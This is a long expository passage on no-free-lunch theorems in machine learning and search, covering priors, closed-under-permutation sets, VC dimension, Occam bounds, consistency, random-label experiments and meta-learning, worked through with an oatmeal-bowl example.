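In *Meta induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, Schurz considers Wolpert's condition on the loss arguably too strong and distinguishes it from a weaker one, which requires only that the possible losses add up to the same total for every answer. The absolute difference between p and the label meets the weaker condition because its two possible values, p and 1 − p, always add up to 1. Cautious and definite answers therefore again have the same average loss. Squared error fails even the weaker condition.

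*The Existence of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) examines how learners can differ in average error without any assumption about targets. Wolpert (1995), an earlier report on the same subject, accepts that such differences can occur under squared error. But it adds that every learner does as well on average as a "randomized" version of itself, so a learner's average error still gives no reason to trust it.

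In the oatmeal example, suppose one learner studies the tasted bowls and answers 0.8 for untasted bowls that resemble the tasty ones and 0.2 for the others. By the formula above, its average loss is 1/4 + 0.3² = 0.34 per answer. A learner that tosses a coin to choose between 0.8 and 0.2 has the same average loss. Both would do better to answer 1/2 for every untasted bowl, whatever the tasted ones were like.

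### Which priors keep the equality?

The proof in the previous section assumed that every target has the same prior probability, but a much weaker condition is enough. With zero-one loss and a fixed training set, all learners have the same expected error if, given the data, each of the k labels has probability 1/k at each unseen input, because every prediction is then wrong with probability 1 − 1/k. The equality fails if one label is more probable than another at an unseen input that can occur in the test. A learner that predicts the more probable label there has a lower expected error than one that predicts the other label and makes the same predictions everywhere else.

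Some very uneven priors meet the condition. Suppose the cook always makes an even number of tasty bowls, and the 128 menus that fit this habit are equally probable. This prior rules out half of all targets. After five bowls, four completions remain, and each untasted bowl is tasty in exactly two of them. After six bowls, two completions remain, and each untasted bowl is tasty in one. Every learner still has an expected error of 1/2 in both cases. The habit determines the last label only after the seventh bowl. At that point, a learner that assumes an even number makes no error, while one that assumes an odd number is always wrong.

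Learners can also have the same average error but different risks. Suppose that, after five bowls, the other three are equally likely to be all tasty or all bad. The majority rule then has an error of 0 or 1, while a learner that predicts one tasty bowl and two bad ones has an error of 1/3 or 2/3. Both have an expected error of 1/2.

Under Laplace's prior, which makes every proportion of tasty bowls equally probable, the tasted bowls carry information about the others, and the majority and minority rules no longer have equal expected errors. After four tasty bowls and one bad one, the next bowl is tasty with probability (4 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 5/7, so the expected error is 2/7 for the majority rule and 5/7 for the minority rule.

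A prior can also make unseen labels predictable without making them learnable. If each bowl is tasty with probability 0.9, independently of the rest, a learner that always predicts "tasty" has an expected error of 0.1. Even five bad bowls in a row would give it no reason to change its next prediction, because earlier bowls carry no information about later ones.

To avoid priors, one can fix the target and average over hypotheses instead, as Wolpert's 1995 report also does. Given a true menu, all 256 menus are possible hypotheses. Eight of them are right about all five tasted bowls, one for each way of labeling the other three, and their average error on those three is 1/2. The eight that are wrong about all five tasted bowls also have an average error of 1/2 on the other three. This is true whatever the true menu is, so it holds under every prior.

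A good record on the data is informative only if the hypotheses under consideration are related to the target in some way. Wolpert uses averages of this kind to argue that cross-validation has no Bayesian justification. He also finds a natural restriction on the learners under which anti-cross-validation is a better choice than cross-validation.

### Searching for the best input

A companion theorem concerns search, where the aim is to find an input with a good value and not to predict every label. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider rules that try one input at a time, observe its value, and use the values found so far to choose the next input. They compare rules only by the values found and do not count repeat visits. For any two search rules a and b, and any sequence v of m values,

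Σ P(v | f, m, a) = Σ P(v | f, m, b), with both sums over all functions f.

The proof resembles the breakfast example in the previous section. A rule chooses its first input before it has seen any values, and the values it has seen determine each later input. A sequence of m values therefore fixes the function at m inputs and leaves the other n − m free, so with k possible values, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions produce that sequence, whichever rule is used. With eight bowls, a diner looking for a tasty one fails in the first three tries on 32 of the 256 menus, or 1/8, whatever order they taste in. For the same reason, averaged over all functions, a rule that always moves uphill finds high values no more often than one that always moves downhill.

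Wolpert and Macready extend the result to functions that change during the search, if one averages over all the ways they could change. If the searcher knows how the function changes, the equality can fail. Suppose the eight bowls are in a circle and every recipe moves one place to the right after each tasting. A diner who also moves one place to the right tastes the same recipe three times and finds a tasty one on half the menus. A diner who moves one place to the left tastes three different recipes and finds a tasty one on 7/8 of the menus.

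### Sets closed under permutation

The search theorem also holds for some smaller sets of functions. In *The No Free Lunch and Problem Description Length* (2001), Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved that it holds for a set exactly when the set is closed under permutation. This means that if we take any function in the set and shuffle its values among the inputs, the result is also in the set.

With three bowls, exactly one of them tasty, there are three possible menus: TNN, NTN and NNT. Shuffling the labels on a menu always gives one of the three, so the set is closed under shuffling. Whatever order a diner chooses, the tasty bowl comes first on one menu, second on another and third on the last, so finding it takes two tries on average. If we remove NNT, the set is no longer closed. A diner who tries bowl 1 and then bowl 2 now needs 1.5 tries on average, while one who starts with bowl 3 needs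 2.5.

Igel and Toussaint counted the closed sets in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* (2003). Two functions are shuffled versions of each other, and belong to the same group, if each value occurs as often in one as in the other. A closed set contains all or none of the functions in each group. With n inputs and k values, there are C(n + k − 1, n) groups, and every non-empty choice of groups gives a closed set.

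| Bowls | Groups | Closed sets | All non-empty sets of menus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 15 | 255 |
| 8 | 9 | 511 | about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ |

A set of functions is closed under permutation if shuffling any member's outputs among its inputs always gives another function in the set. With three inputs and two possible outputs, about 6% of nonempty sets are closed. With eight inputs, the share falls to about 4 in 10⁷⁵. Igel and Toussaint point out that natural restrictions, such as a limit on how much a function may change between neighboring inputs, usually produce sets that are not closed, because shuffling can give neighboring inputs very different outputs.

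The count is weaker evidence against the theorem than it seems. It gives every set of functions equal weight, the kind of uniform weighting that critics reject when Wolpert applies it to targets. It also measures only how rare exact equality is. Removing one menu from the full set of 256 leaves a set that is no longer closed. But every search rule has the same total score over all 256 menus, so if scores run from 0 to 1, the average scores of any two rules over the remaining menus differ by at most 1/255.

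Closure under permutation makes all search rules perform equally well on average, but it does not do the same for prediction rules. The three menus with exactly one tasty bowl form a closed set, yet a learner that knows the set and has tasted two bad bowls can be certain that the third is tasty. Similarly, Laplace's prior gives the same probability to all menus with the same number of tasty bowls, so no tasting order is better than another, but the majority rule still predicts better than the minority rule. Because the search and supervised learning theorems require different conditions, a failure of one is not evidence about the other.

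### Comparing the largest losses

Two learners with the same average performance can still differ in how badly one can lose to the other on a single target. Wolpert calls this a head-to-head minimax distinction. It exists when learner A beats learner B by some margin on at least one target, but B never beats A by that margin on any target.

The majority and minority rules are an example. By the errors calculated in the previous section, the majority rule's error is 1 lower than the minority rule's when all eight bowls are alike, but at most 3/7 higher, which happens when four of them are tasty.

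The same holds when cross-validation and anti-cross-validation choose between these two rules. Cross-validation wins by 1 if all the bowls are alike. Anti-cross-validation could win by 1 only if it were right about every untasted bowl after every possible choice of five. That can't happen on a mixed menu, because some choices leave both tasty and bad bowls untasted, and each rule gives all the untasted bowls the same label.

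In his 2020 paper, Wolpert speculates that distinctions like these might one day justify cross-validation. They could appeal to someone who must choose a learner in advance and wants to limit how much worse it can do than a particular alternative. But the majority rule still loses on 182 of the 256 targets, and judging whether the target is likely to be one of them requires a prior.

The distinction also disappears once the training data has been seen. After four tasty bowls and one bad one, either rule can win by 1, depending on the other three bowls. By the label-swapping argument in the previous section, the same balance holds between any two learners for any fixed training set.

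### Which exceptions help with unseen inputs?

After tasting five bowls, the diner still has to predict the other three. If the score includes inputs already seen, the diner gets credit for remembering the five, and a low Rényi entropy makes it more likely that one of them will come up again. Under squared error, the safest prediction for each of the other three is 1/2, whether or not the five were tasty. A minimax comparison gives the diner a reason to choose the majority rule before tasting any bowls, but no reason to prefer its predictions once the five results are known.

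The diner can predict better than guessing only if the prior makes some labels more probable than others at the untasted bowls. To learn from the five tasted bowls, the diner also needs a prior that links their labels to those of the rest. The even-number habit provides this link too late to help with three bowls left, whereas Laplace's prior provides it from the first bowl. The prior most often proposed as fitting the real world favors simple targets.

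## How can learning theory give guarantees if no learner is best?

Learning theory is the mathematical study of how many examples a learner needs and how far one can trust its results. Its textbooks include both a no-free-lunch theorem and proofs that some learners are better than others. These results are compatible because the theory's guarantees compare a learner only with the functions in its model class, the set of functions it can choose from.

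### A bad task for every learner

The textbook theorem is theorem 5.1 of *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014). Suppose there are two labels and the learner sees fewer than half as many examples as there are possible inputs. Then for every learner there is a target function and a distribution of inputs on which, with probability at least 1/7, the learner has a true error of at least 1/8. The true error is the probability of a wrong label on a new input from the same distribution, whether or not that input was in the training data. A learner that always returns this target makes no errors on the same task.

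To prove this, we pick 2m inputs, make them equally likely, and give all other inputs probability zero. After m draws the learner has seen at most half of these inputs, so by the argument in the previous section its expected error is at least 1/4 on at least one labeling.

The last step turns this expected error into a probability. Let p be the probability that the error is 1/8 or more. The error is at most 1 in those cases and below 1/8 in the others, so the expected error is at most p + (1 − p)/8. This can reach 1/4 only if p is at least 1/7.

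With eight bowls of oatmeal, the no-free-lunch theorem applies to anyone who has had three breakfasts. The cook serves six of the bowls equally often and never serves the other two. For each method of learning from three breakfasts, there is some menu on which it does badly.

Unlike Wolpert's theorem, which averages over all targets, this one is about a single bad target, which can differ for each learner, so nobody has to justify the average. Its conclusion is also weaker, because it allows one learner to be better than another on every target. For example, the memorizer from the previous section has a lower expected true error on every menu than a learner that guesses every label.

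### Competing with the best function in a class

If any function can be the target, every learner does badly on some task. Learning theorists therefore fix a model class and ask how close the learner comes to the best function in it. They assume that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, which can be any distribution, including one with noisy labels.

The simplest learner of this kind uses empirical risk minimization, which means choosing the function in the class with the fewest errors on the training data. The chosen function's true error has two parts. The approximation error is the true error of the best function in the class, and the estimation error is how much worse the chosen function is than that best one.

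For a finite class, we can bound the estimation error in a few lines. The training error of a single fixed function on m examples is like the share of heads in m tosses of a biased coin. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that it differs from the true error by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²). With N functions in the class, the probability that this happens to at least one of them is at most N times that bound. For 1,000 functions, 10,000 examples and ε = 0.03, that is about 1 in 33,000. Otherwise, every function's training error is within 0.03 of its true error, so the true error of the function with the lowest training error is at most 0.06 above the lowest in the class.

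Sterkenburg and Grünwald prove a neater version for the average over training sets. The expected estimation error is at most

√(ln N / (2m)).

For the same 1,000 functions and 10,000 examples, this is about 0.019. A million functions would raise it only to about 0.026, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of functions.

The bound does not cover the approximation error. The nineteen-number example from Ebtekar and colleagues had two classes, the straight lines and the cubics that begin with x³ − 4x². Each contains 361 functions, so both have the same bound. If the target is f(x) = x and all nineteen inputs are equally common, the lines have an approximation error of 0. The best cubic agrees with the target on only three inputs, so the cubics have an approximation error of 16/19, or about 84%. Ebtekar and colleagues note that theory provides a reason to use a small class, which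 is to prevent overfitting, but no way to tell which small class contains a good function.

A bad choice of class usually shows up in the training error. One of these cubics can match the line at three different inputs only if the inputs add up to 4 modulo 19, as 4, 8 and 11 do. Most other samples would expose the mistake. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, treats this as a separate benefit of small classes, which he calls "what you see is what you get". If a small class is bad, its user will probably find that out, but not which other class would be good.

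### Measuring infinite classes

Many useful classes are infinite, so counting their members gives no bound. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the example of a shopper who judges mangoes by color and softness. Each mango is a point in a square, and the shopper draws a straight line to separate the good mangoes from the bad. There are infinitely many lines, but for 100 mangoes with no three on the same line, they produce only 9,902 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible labelings.

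The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures this flexibility. A class shatters a set of inputs if its functions can produce every possible labeling of the set. The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set it shatters. Straight lines in the plane have a VC dimension of 3. They can produce all eight labelings of three points that are not in a row, but they cannot produce all sixteen labelings of any set of four points. For example, no line separates one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other pair.

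The number of adjustable parameters can be a poor guide to VC dimension. Classifiers that label a point x by whether sin(αx) is positive have only one parameter, α, but their VC dimension is infinite, because for every m there are m points that they can label in all 2ᵐ ways.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1971 that training errors come close to true errors for all functions in a class at once, whatever the distribution, exactly when the VC dimension is finite. If it is some number d, then with probability at least 1 − δ the gap is at most a constant times

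√((d + ln(1/δ)) / m).

The textbook no-free-lunch theorem proves half of this result. If a class shatters 2m inputs, it includes every labeling of them, so it contains the target function of the task on which the learner does badly. With m examples, the learner can do much worse than the best function in the class, which makes no errors. A class with infinite VC dimension shatters sets of every size, so no number of examples is enough for every distribution. The class of all functions on an infinite set of inputs has infinite VC dimension, so a guarantee of this kind always requires a restriction bias.

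### Weights instead of a fixed class

A preference bias can also give a guarantee. Suppose that, before seeing any data, someone gives each function f a weight w(f), and that the weights add up to at most 1. The proof for finite classes allowed every function the same probability of a misleading training error. If we instead allow each function a probability of w(f) × δ, the total is still at most δ. Hoeffding's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all functions at once,

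true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/w(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)).

The margin on the right depends on the weight of the chosen function. The table gives the margin for 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05.

| Weight of the chosen function | Margin |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.04 |
| 2⁻²⁰ | 0.09 |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.19 |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.59 |

With two labels, a margin of 0.59 is useless, because guessing has an error of 0.5. Since the weights add up to at most 1, most functions in a large set must have tiny weights. If there are n inputs and 2ⁿ possible targets, the average weight is at most 2⁻ⁿ. A function with that weight has a margin above 0.83 whenever the learner has seen fewer than n/2 examples. The bound is therefore useful for only a small minority of targets, as we would expect from the no-free-lunch theorems.

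People often call this the Occam bound, after William of Ockham, the medieval philosopher associated with the advice to prefer simple explanations. If we write each function in a code in which no codeword is the beginning of another, we can give a function with an L-bit codeword the weight 2⁻ᴸ. Functions with short descriptions then have small margins. But the proof works for any weights fixed before anyone looks at the data. If we give the weight 1/2 to the cubic x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, the bound is just as valid, and the margin is smaller for the cubic than for the line. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David accept this, and Sterkenburg quotes their conclusion that "there is no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses".

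Structural risk minimization, another method from Vapnik and Chervonenkis, combines weights with VC dimension. The user arranges a large class as a sequence of smaller ones, for example boundary curves of degree 1, degree 2 and so on. Each smaller class has a finite VC dimension, but their union has an infinite one. The learner picks the function that minimizes training error plus a penalty. The penalty increases with the VC dimension of the function's class and decreases with the weight of that class. With high probability, the chosen function's true error exceeds that of the best function in the sequence by at most about twice the best function's penalty. Nobody knows that penalty in advance, because the best function is unknown.

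Sterkenburg argues that this justifies a preference for simplicity without assuming that the world is simple. Anyone who wants such a guarantee for a very large class has to trade fit against the flexibility of the smaller classes within it, even if the best function is in a flexible one. He proves that empirical risk minimization alone cannot give this guarantee when the VC dimension is infinite, though he admits that he has not ruled out every other method. The argument is a good reason to have some ordering, but not to start with straight lines rather than the special cubics, because each ordering has its own valid guarantee.

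### Learners that succeed in the limit

A nearest-neighbor learner labels a new input by a majority vote among the k training inputs closest to it. In *Consistent Nonparametric Regression* (1977), Charles Stone proved that if k grows with the number of examples but shrinks toward zero as a fraction of it, the learner's expected error approaches the lowest possible error on every distribution. Statisticians call this universal consistency, and it looks like a counterexample to the no-free-lunch theorems.

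Stone's result is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems because it sets no limit on how many examples the learner may need. Suppose the learner gets m examples and the inputs are spread evenly over 1,000m points. The learner sees at most one point in a thousand, so its true error, averaged over all labelings, is at least 0.4995. So for every m, there is a task on which the learner is barely better than guessing after m examples. By Stone's theorem, it will eventually learn that task, but however many examples that takes, there is another task with more points on which it is still barely better than guessing.

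Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition* (1996), give a stronger result in which the task stays fixed as the number of examples grows. The result applies to any sequence of numbers that starts at 1/16 or below and falls to zero, however slowly. For every learner, there is a distribution on which a perfect function exists, yet the learner's expected error after n examples is at least the nth number in the sequence. So no learner has a rate of improvement that holds for all distributions.

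A learner can even be universally consistent without generalizing. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a memorizer that answers 0 for every input it has not seen. If the possible inputs can be listed one by one, this learner is universally consistent, because a finite number of inputs makes up nearly all the probability and the learner eventually sees them all. If the inputs are spread evenly over the real numbers between 0 and 1, the same learner fails because it practically never sees an input twice. Nearest-neighbor learners still succeed there because on a small enough scale the best label rarely changes from one point to the next. How small the scale must be depends on the unknown distribution.

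The guarantees in this section differ in what one must know to work out how many examples are enough:

| Guarantee | A learner that has it | The number of examples needed depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly as good as the best in the class, at a known rate | Empirical risk minimization with a finite VC dimension | The accuracy and confidence required |
| Nearly as good as any given function in a large class | Structural risk minimization | Also that function's place in the ordering |
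| Nearly optimal in the end | Nearest neighbors, with k chosen as above | Also the unknown distribution |

Gordon Belot's *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2021) shows that no method for predicting an endless sequence is best, even when methods are judged by success in the limit. Belot considers computable learners, meaning those a computer program can carry out, and doesn't average over sequences. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe two kinds of result. One is that for every learner there is another that succeeds wherever the first does and in some further cases. The other is that every learner has an "evil twin" that succeeds only where the original learner fails.

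Suppose a learner succeeds if it makes only a finite number of mistakes. One learner predicts every morning, forever, whether breakfast will be tasty, and its "evil twin" always predicts the opposite. If either is wrong on only finitely many days, the other is wrong on all the remaining days, so they cannot both succeed.

To build the better learner, we use a cook who always does the opposite of what the original learner predicts. Since the original learner is computable, so is this cook's sequence of breakfasts. The new learner predicts that sequence until a breakfast differs from it, then copies the original learner. It makes no mistakes with this cook, while the original learner is wrong every day. With any other cook, it makes at most finitely many more mistakes than the original. The same construction can improve the new learner, and every learner after it. Some learners are therefore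 better than others in this setting, contrary to the slogan that all are equivalent, but none is best.

### Learners that take a model as input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald use these guarantees to answer Wolpert. The no-free-lunch theorems are about rules that turn data alone into predictions. Empirical risk minimization becomes such a rule only when it is given a model class. Similarly, cross-validation needs a list of candidate learners, and Bayesian learning needs a prior. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call these methods model-dependent, and they think it is reasonable to ask only that a method do as well as possible with whatever model it is given.

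By this standard, empirical risk minimization is clearly better than its opposite, which picks the function with the most training errors. The same proof shows that the first method comes close to the best function in the class and that the opposite method comes close to the worst. The argument also applies to cross-validation. If a practitioner trains N candidates on half of m examples and selects the one with the fewest errors on the other half, its expected error is at most √(ln N / m) above that of the best candidate. Anti-cross-validation, which selects the candidate with the most errors, comes close to the worst candidate. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call it an "aberration" to regard a method and its opposite as equally justified.

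Wolpert proved that the two methods have the same off-training-set error under a uniform average, and this is consistent with the bound on estimation error. Suppose inputs have 40 yes-or-no features and are all equally common, and the learner has a million examples. A new input is then so unlikely to appear in the training set that the expected true error and the expected off-training-set error differ by less than about one in a million. For a class of 1,000 functions, the expected estimation error is at most 0.002, so one method comes within 0.002 of the best function in the class and the other within 0.002 of the worst. Under the uniform average, both methods have an expected error of about 0.5, so the best and worst functions must also have expected errors very close to 0.5. The two methods perform equally because even the best function in the class is, on average, barely better than guessing.

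Similar reasoning applies to single tasks. In this example, if the opposite method beats guessing and empirical risk minimization does worse than guessing, every function in the class must have an error within about 0.002 of 0.5. Such tasks exist, but the opposite method barely beats guessing on them.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald connect their view to the philosopher Elliott Sober's criticism of Hume. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but it does not follow that they all rest on the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. A shopper who judges mangoes by color and softness makes an assumption only about mangoes. This view is closer to how people justify inferences in practice, and it explains why nobody has to prove that the world is suited to learning in general before using a particular method.

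Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that the local assumptions still need justification. The shopper trusts color and softness because of earlier experience, but learning from that experience also required assumptions, and tracing these back soon leads to Hume's problem. The guarantees also require test cases to come from the same distribution as the training data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald's argument therefore defends the choice of method once a model is given, but it does not show that the predictions will be good, since that depends on the model.

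### What a good fit is worth

Wolpert remarks that a low training error and a small VC dimension do not ensure a low off-training-set error, an objection that seems to apply even when the model class is small. This does not contradict Vapnik and Chervonenkis's theorem, because the two statements concern different probabilities.

Suppose a class contains 1,000 functions, the learner receives 100 examples with different inputs, and all targets are equally probable. The labels are then like coin tosses, and the probability that at least one function in the class fits all of them is at most 1,000/2¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻²⁸. The guarantee holds because a perfect fit almost never happens. If one does happen, Wolpert's proof for a fixed training set still applies, and the expected off-training-set error is 1/2. Sterkenburg makes the general point that these guarantees give probabilities before anyone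 draws the sample. It takes a further step to conclude from a low observed training error that the true error is probably low.

A prior can supply that step even if it gives the class a low probability. Suppose the target has only a one-in-a-million chance of being in the class, and the labels are otherwise coin tosses. After a perfect fit to 100 examples, the probability that the labels are coin tosses is less than 1 in 10²¹. The uniform prior gives the class a far lower probability, about 10⁻²⁹⁸ with 1,000 possible inputs, and the same fit raises this to at most about 10⁻²⁶⁸.

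Wolpert's remark is therefore correct, but it matters in practice only to someone who is almost certain beforehand that the class contains nothing useful. Anyone with even a slight reason to think a small class might contain something useful can learn a lot from a good fit. That reason has to come from something other than the 100 examples.

### Networks that fit random labels

All of this assumes that the model class is small enough for a good fit to be surprising. *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang and colleagues, 2017) cast doubt on that assumption for large neural networks. The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories such as cats, trucks and ships, with 50,000 for training. One of the networks, a small version of a design called Inception, had about 1.65 million adjustable weights.

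The network trained on the true labels classified every training photograph and about 89% of the test photographs correctly. Zhang and colleagues then replaced each training label with a random one and trained the network again. It still matched every training label, but it classified only about 10% of the test photographs correctly, the same as guessing.

If a network can fit all 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways of assigning ten labels to 50,000 photographs, its class contains at least that many functions, and the bound √(ln N / (2m)) comes to more than 1.07. An error rate can never exceed 1, so the bound gives no information.

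Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that if training reached only a small part of the full class, the network should have failed to fit the random labels, so such a limit does not solve the puzzle. Regularization, which adjusts training to favor less flexible functions, does not solve it either. When Zhang and colleagues switched off their regularizers, including a penalty on large weights, test accuracy with the true labels fell only from about 89% to 86%.

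The experiment does not contradict any theorem, because a learner needs a small VC dimension only for a guarantee that covers every distribution, not to do well on a particular one. But a bound that depends only on the network, the training method and the number of examples has to hold for the random labels as well as the true ones. With random labels, the gap between training and test error was about 90 percentage points. The bound must allow for a gap that large, so it cannot explain why the gap was only 11 points with the true labels. Any explanation has to involve how well the true labels suit the functions that training tends to find. Many newer explanations rely on the idea that training tends to find simple functions, although Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem comparable to the classical ones connects this kind of simplicity to low error.

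This argument applies only partly to the bound with weights, because that bound's margin depends on which function the learner chose. A network trained on the true labels may compute a function with a much greater weight than one trained on random labels. Ebtekar and colleagues consider it an open question whether bounds of any kind can account for practical networks, and they cite both negative results and some encouraging ones. Even if a bound of this type succeeded, someone would have to choose weights that favor the functions found in real tasks before seeing the data.

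## Can a learner get its bias from experience?

Earlier tasks are an obvious place to look for a bias that suits real tasks. A practitioner who has worked on hundreds of prediction problems knows which learners did well on them. Cross-validation compares learners on data from the problem at hand. Evolution has also shaped the brains that people and animals are born with. If experience of this kind could supply the whole bias, data alone would determine predictions after all.

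Researchers call learning across problems meta-learning. Wolpert describes one version, in which someone runs several search methods on a sample of real problems and trains a learner on the results to predict how the methods will compare on new problems. He points out that the no-free-lunch theorem applies to this learner too.

### Each past problem is one data point

Ebtekar and colleagues prove this with the same counting fact as before. Suppose there are 100 kitchens, each with its own menu of eight bowls, and a diner knows the complete menus of 99 of them, though in practice people rarely learn every label. Each kitchen is now an input and its whole menu is the label, so there are 100 inputs, one of them unseen, and 2⁸ = 256 possible labels. Then 256 assignments of menus to kitchens fit what the diner knows, one for each possible menu in the last kitchen. This is true even if the 99 known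 menus are all the same.

In general, let K = kⁿ be the number of functions from n inputs to k labels, and suppose a learner has M problems and knows the complete target functions of j of them. Then Kᴹ⁻ʲ sequences of target functions fit its experience. Any given function is the target of the next problem in Kᴹ⁻ʲ⁻¹ of these sequences, or a fraction 1/K of them.

Tasting a few bowls in the last kitchen doesn't make the other 99 menus more useful. After five bowls, eight menus remain possible, the same eight that would remain for a diner who had never eaten anywhere else. Even if the majority rule beat the minority rule in all 99 other kitchens, each rule beats the other on the same number of the eight remaining menus.

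Carrying lessons from old problems to new ones has usually worked, but this record doesn't show that it will keep working, because whole groups of problems then become the data points and the same count applies to them. Schurz (2023), in *In Search for Optimal Methods*, repeats an old warning from the philosopher Wesley Salmon about such arguments. Arguing that induction will keep working because it has worked so far relies on induction itself. Someone who trusts counter-induction, which always expects the opposite of the past pattern, can use the same kind of circular argument to say that it will start working because it has failed so far.

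### A toy model of evolution

Evolution is a good test case because our microbial ancestors presumably knew very little. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures whose genes determine a function that maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. Each day all the creatures face the same input x, and a creature survives only if its function returns x. The population is varied enough at the start that the model needs no mutations. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. The question is whether the survivors do better than chance on the fourth day, when the input is new.

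If the starting population is spread evenly over all functions, one creature in 19 survives each day. After three days, one in 6,859 of the original creatures is left, and the survivors all give the right answers for 4, 8 and 11. On the fourth day, again only one in 19 of those survives. Selection has removed the creatures that were wrong about the old inputs, but the survivors' answers to new inputs are as mixed as they were at the start. The calculation is the same as Bayes' rule with a uniform prior, where the starting population is the prior and the survivors are the posterior.

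A small change to the starting population can greatly change how many creatures survive the fourth day. Suppose that one creature in 1,000 computes f(x) = x and the rest are spread evenly as before. After three days, those creatures make up about 87% of the survivors, and about 88% of the population survives the fourth day. If instead one creature in 1,000 computes the cubic x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), those creatures also make up about 87% of the survivors after three days, but they all die on the fourth day, and less than 1% of the population survives. The selection is identical in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the starting population.

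Molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, so Ebtekar and colleagues think that functions small circuits can compute were probably more common than others when life began. Evolution would then have started with a helpful bias that came from chemistry, not selection.

### What if problems have something in common?

The meta-learning theorem gives equal weight to every sequence of problems, including the vast majority in which the problems are unrelated. Christophe Giraud-Carrier and Foster Provost rejected this equal weighting in *Towards a Justification of Meta-learning* (2005). *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) summarizes their argument that minimal assumptions are enough to escape Wolpert's conclusion, as long as datasets share structure that lets a method for choosing learners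 carry over to new datasets.

Giraud-Carrier and Provost distinguished a weak assumption of machine learning from a strong one. Giraud-Carrier (2008) explains the strong one with a remark by John Rice, who wrote in 1976 about choosing algorithms. Rice observed that people develop most algorithms for a particular class of problems, even though they never define the class.

The diner needs to assume very little. Suppose the diner thinks there is one chance in a million that every cook makes either eight tasty bowls or eight bad ones, each equally likely. Otherwise, all 256 menus are equally likely in every kitchen, whatever the other kitchens serve. Only two of the 256 menus have eight bowls alike, so each such menu the diner sees is 128 times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second. After three such menus in a row, the first hypothesis has a probability of about 68%, and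 after four it has 99.6%. In the fifth kitchen, the diner can taste one bowl and confidently predict the other seven.

This works because the diner gave the shared pattern a small but non-negligible probability at the start. If the diner had instead spread probability evenly over all sequences of 100 menus, the hypothesis that every kitchen serves eight bowls alike would have started at about 2 × 10⁻²¹¹. Seeing four such kitchens would have raised it only to about 5 × 10⁻²⁰³.

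The weak assumption also partly answers Wolpert's complaint that merely denying the uniform prior does not justify any learner. If past problems are a fair sample of future ones, a practitioner may not have to say how the world departs from uniformity. Liu and Guyon (2021) study this case in *Asymptotic Analysis of Meta-learning as a Recommendation Problem*. They assume that tasks come independently from a single distribution, and ask when a system that recommends learners can benefit from past tasks and so, in a sense, "defeat" the theorem.

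With this assumption, the guarantee for finite classes applies to problems as well as examples. Suppose someone tries 20 learners on 500 past problems and picks the one with the lowest average error. On the next problem, its expected error is at most √(ln 20 / 1,000), or about 0.055, above that of the best of the 20. But if the distribution over problems were uniform over all target functions, the 20 learners would have the same expected off-training-set error, and even knowing the distribution exactly would not help in choosing among them.

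A more ambitious system would recommend different learners for different problems. In Rice's framework, it first describes each problem by some features, such as the number of examples, and then uses them to pick a learner. Giraud-Carrier warns that the records may mislead such a system unless a learner performs equally well on problems with the same features. The oatmeal example does not meet this condition, because the eight menus that remain after five bowls all have the same features, yet the majority rule wins on only half of them.

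A blog post about a talk by Provost, *Do you believe in induction?*, makes the practical argument that people need a learner that does well on the problems they actually meet, not on all possible problems, and that experiments are the way to find it. The post acknowledges that success on the last 100 problems may be no evidence of success on the next one. It compares the belief that a good general-purpose learner will keep working to the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow, which nobody can prove but which may well be right.

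Sterkenburg lists the weak assumption among answers that require the universe's structure to happen to match our biases. This is fair, but the assumption is still much easier to accept than a claim about which functions are likely. Most people who use machine learning surely believe that their next problem will have something in common with their previous ones. The meta-learning theorem shows only that the previous problems alone cannot justify this belief.

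### Choosing among 100 million models

Goldblum and colleagues argue that software could take over much of the work of choosing a learner. They imagine a practitioner with 100 million models who tests them all on 20,000 validation examples and picks the one with the fewest errors. One might expect the winner to owe its score mostly to luck. To check, we can use the bound with weights from the previous section, giving each model a weight of 10⁻⁸ and allowing a 1% chance of failure:

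√((ln 10⁸ + ln 100) / (2 × 20,000)) = √(23.03 / 40,000) ≈ 0.024.

So with at least 99% probability, the winner's true error is at most 2.4 percentage points above its validation error. Goldblum and colleagues report a gap of less than 3.4 points, which is the result without the 2 in the denominator. That bound is also correct, but looser than necessary. A billion times as many models would raise the margin only from 2.4 to 3.3 points.

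Goldblum and colleagues also suggest choosing among all models that fit in a short piece of code, since one nearly state-of-the-art vision model takes only 280 characters. They expect tens of thousands of examples to be enough, which seems too optimistic if one wants a tight guarantee. With 128 possible characters, there are 2¹⁹⁶⁰ strings of that length, and the same formula gives a margin of about 18 percentage points with 20,000 examples and 12 with 50,000. Running every such program would also be impossible, though they already call their selection procedure impractical for 100 million models.

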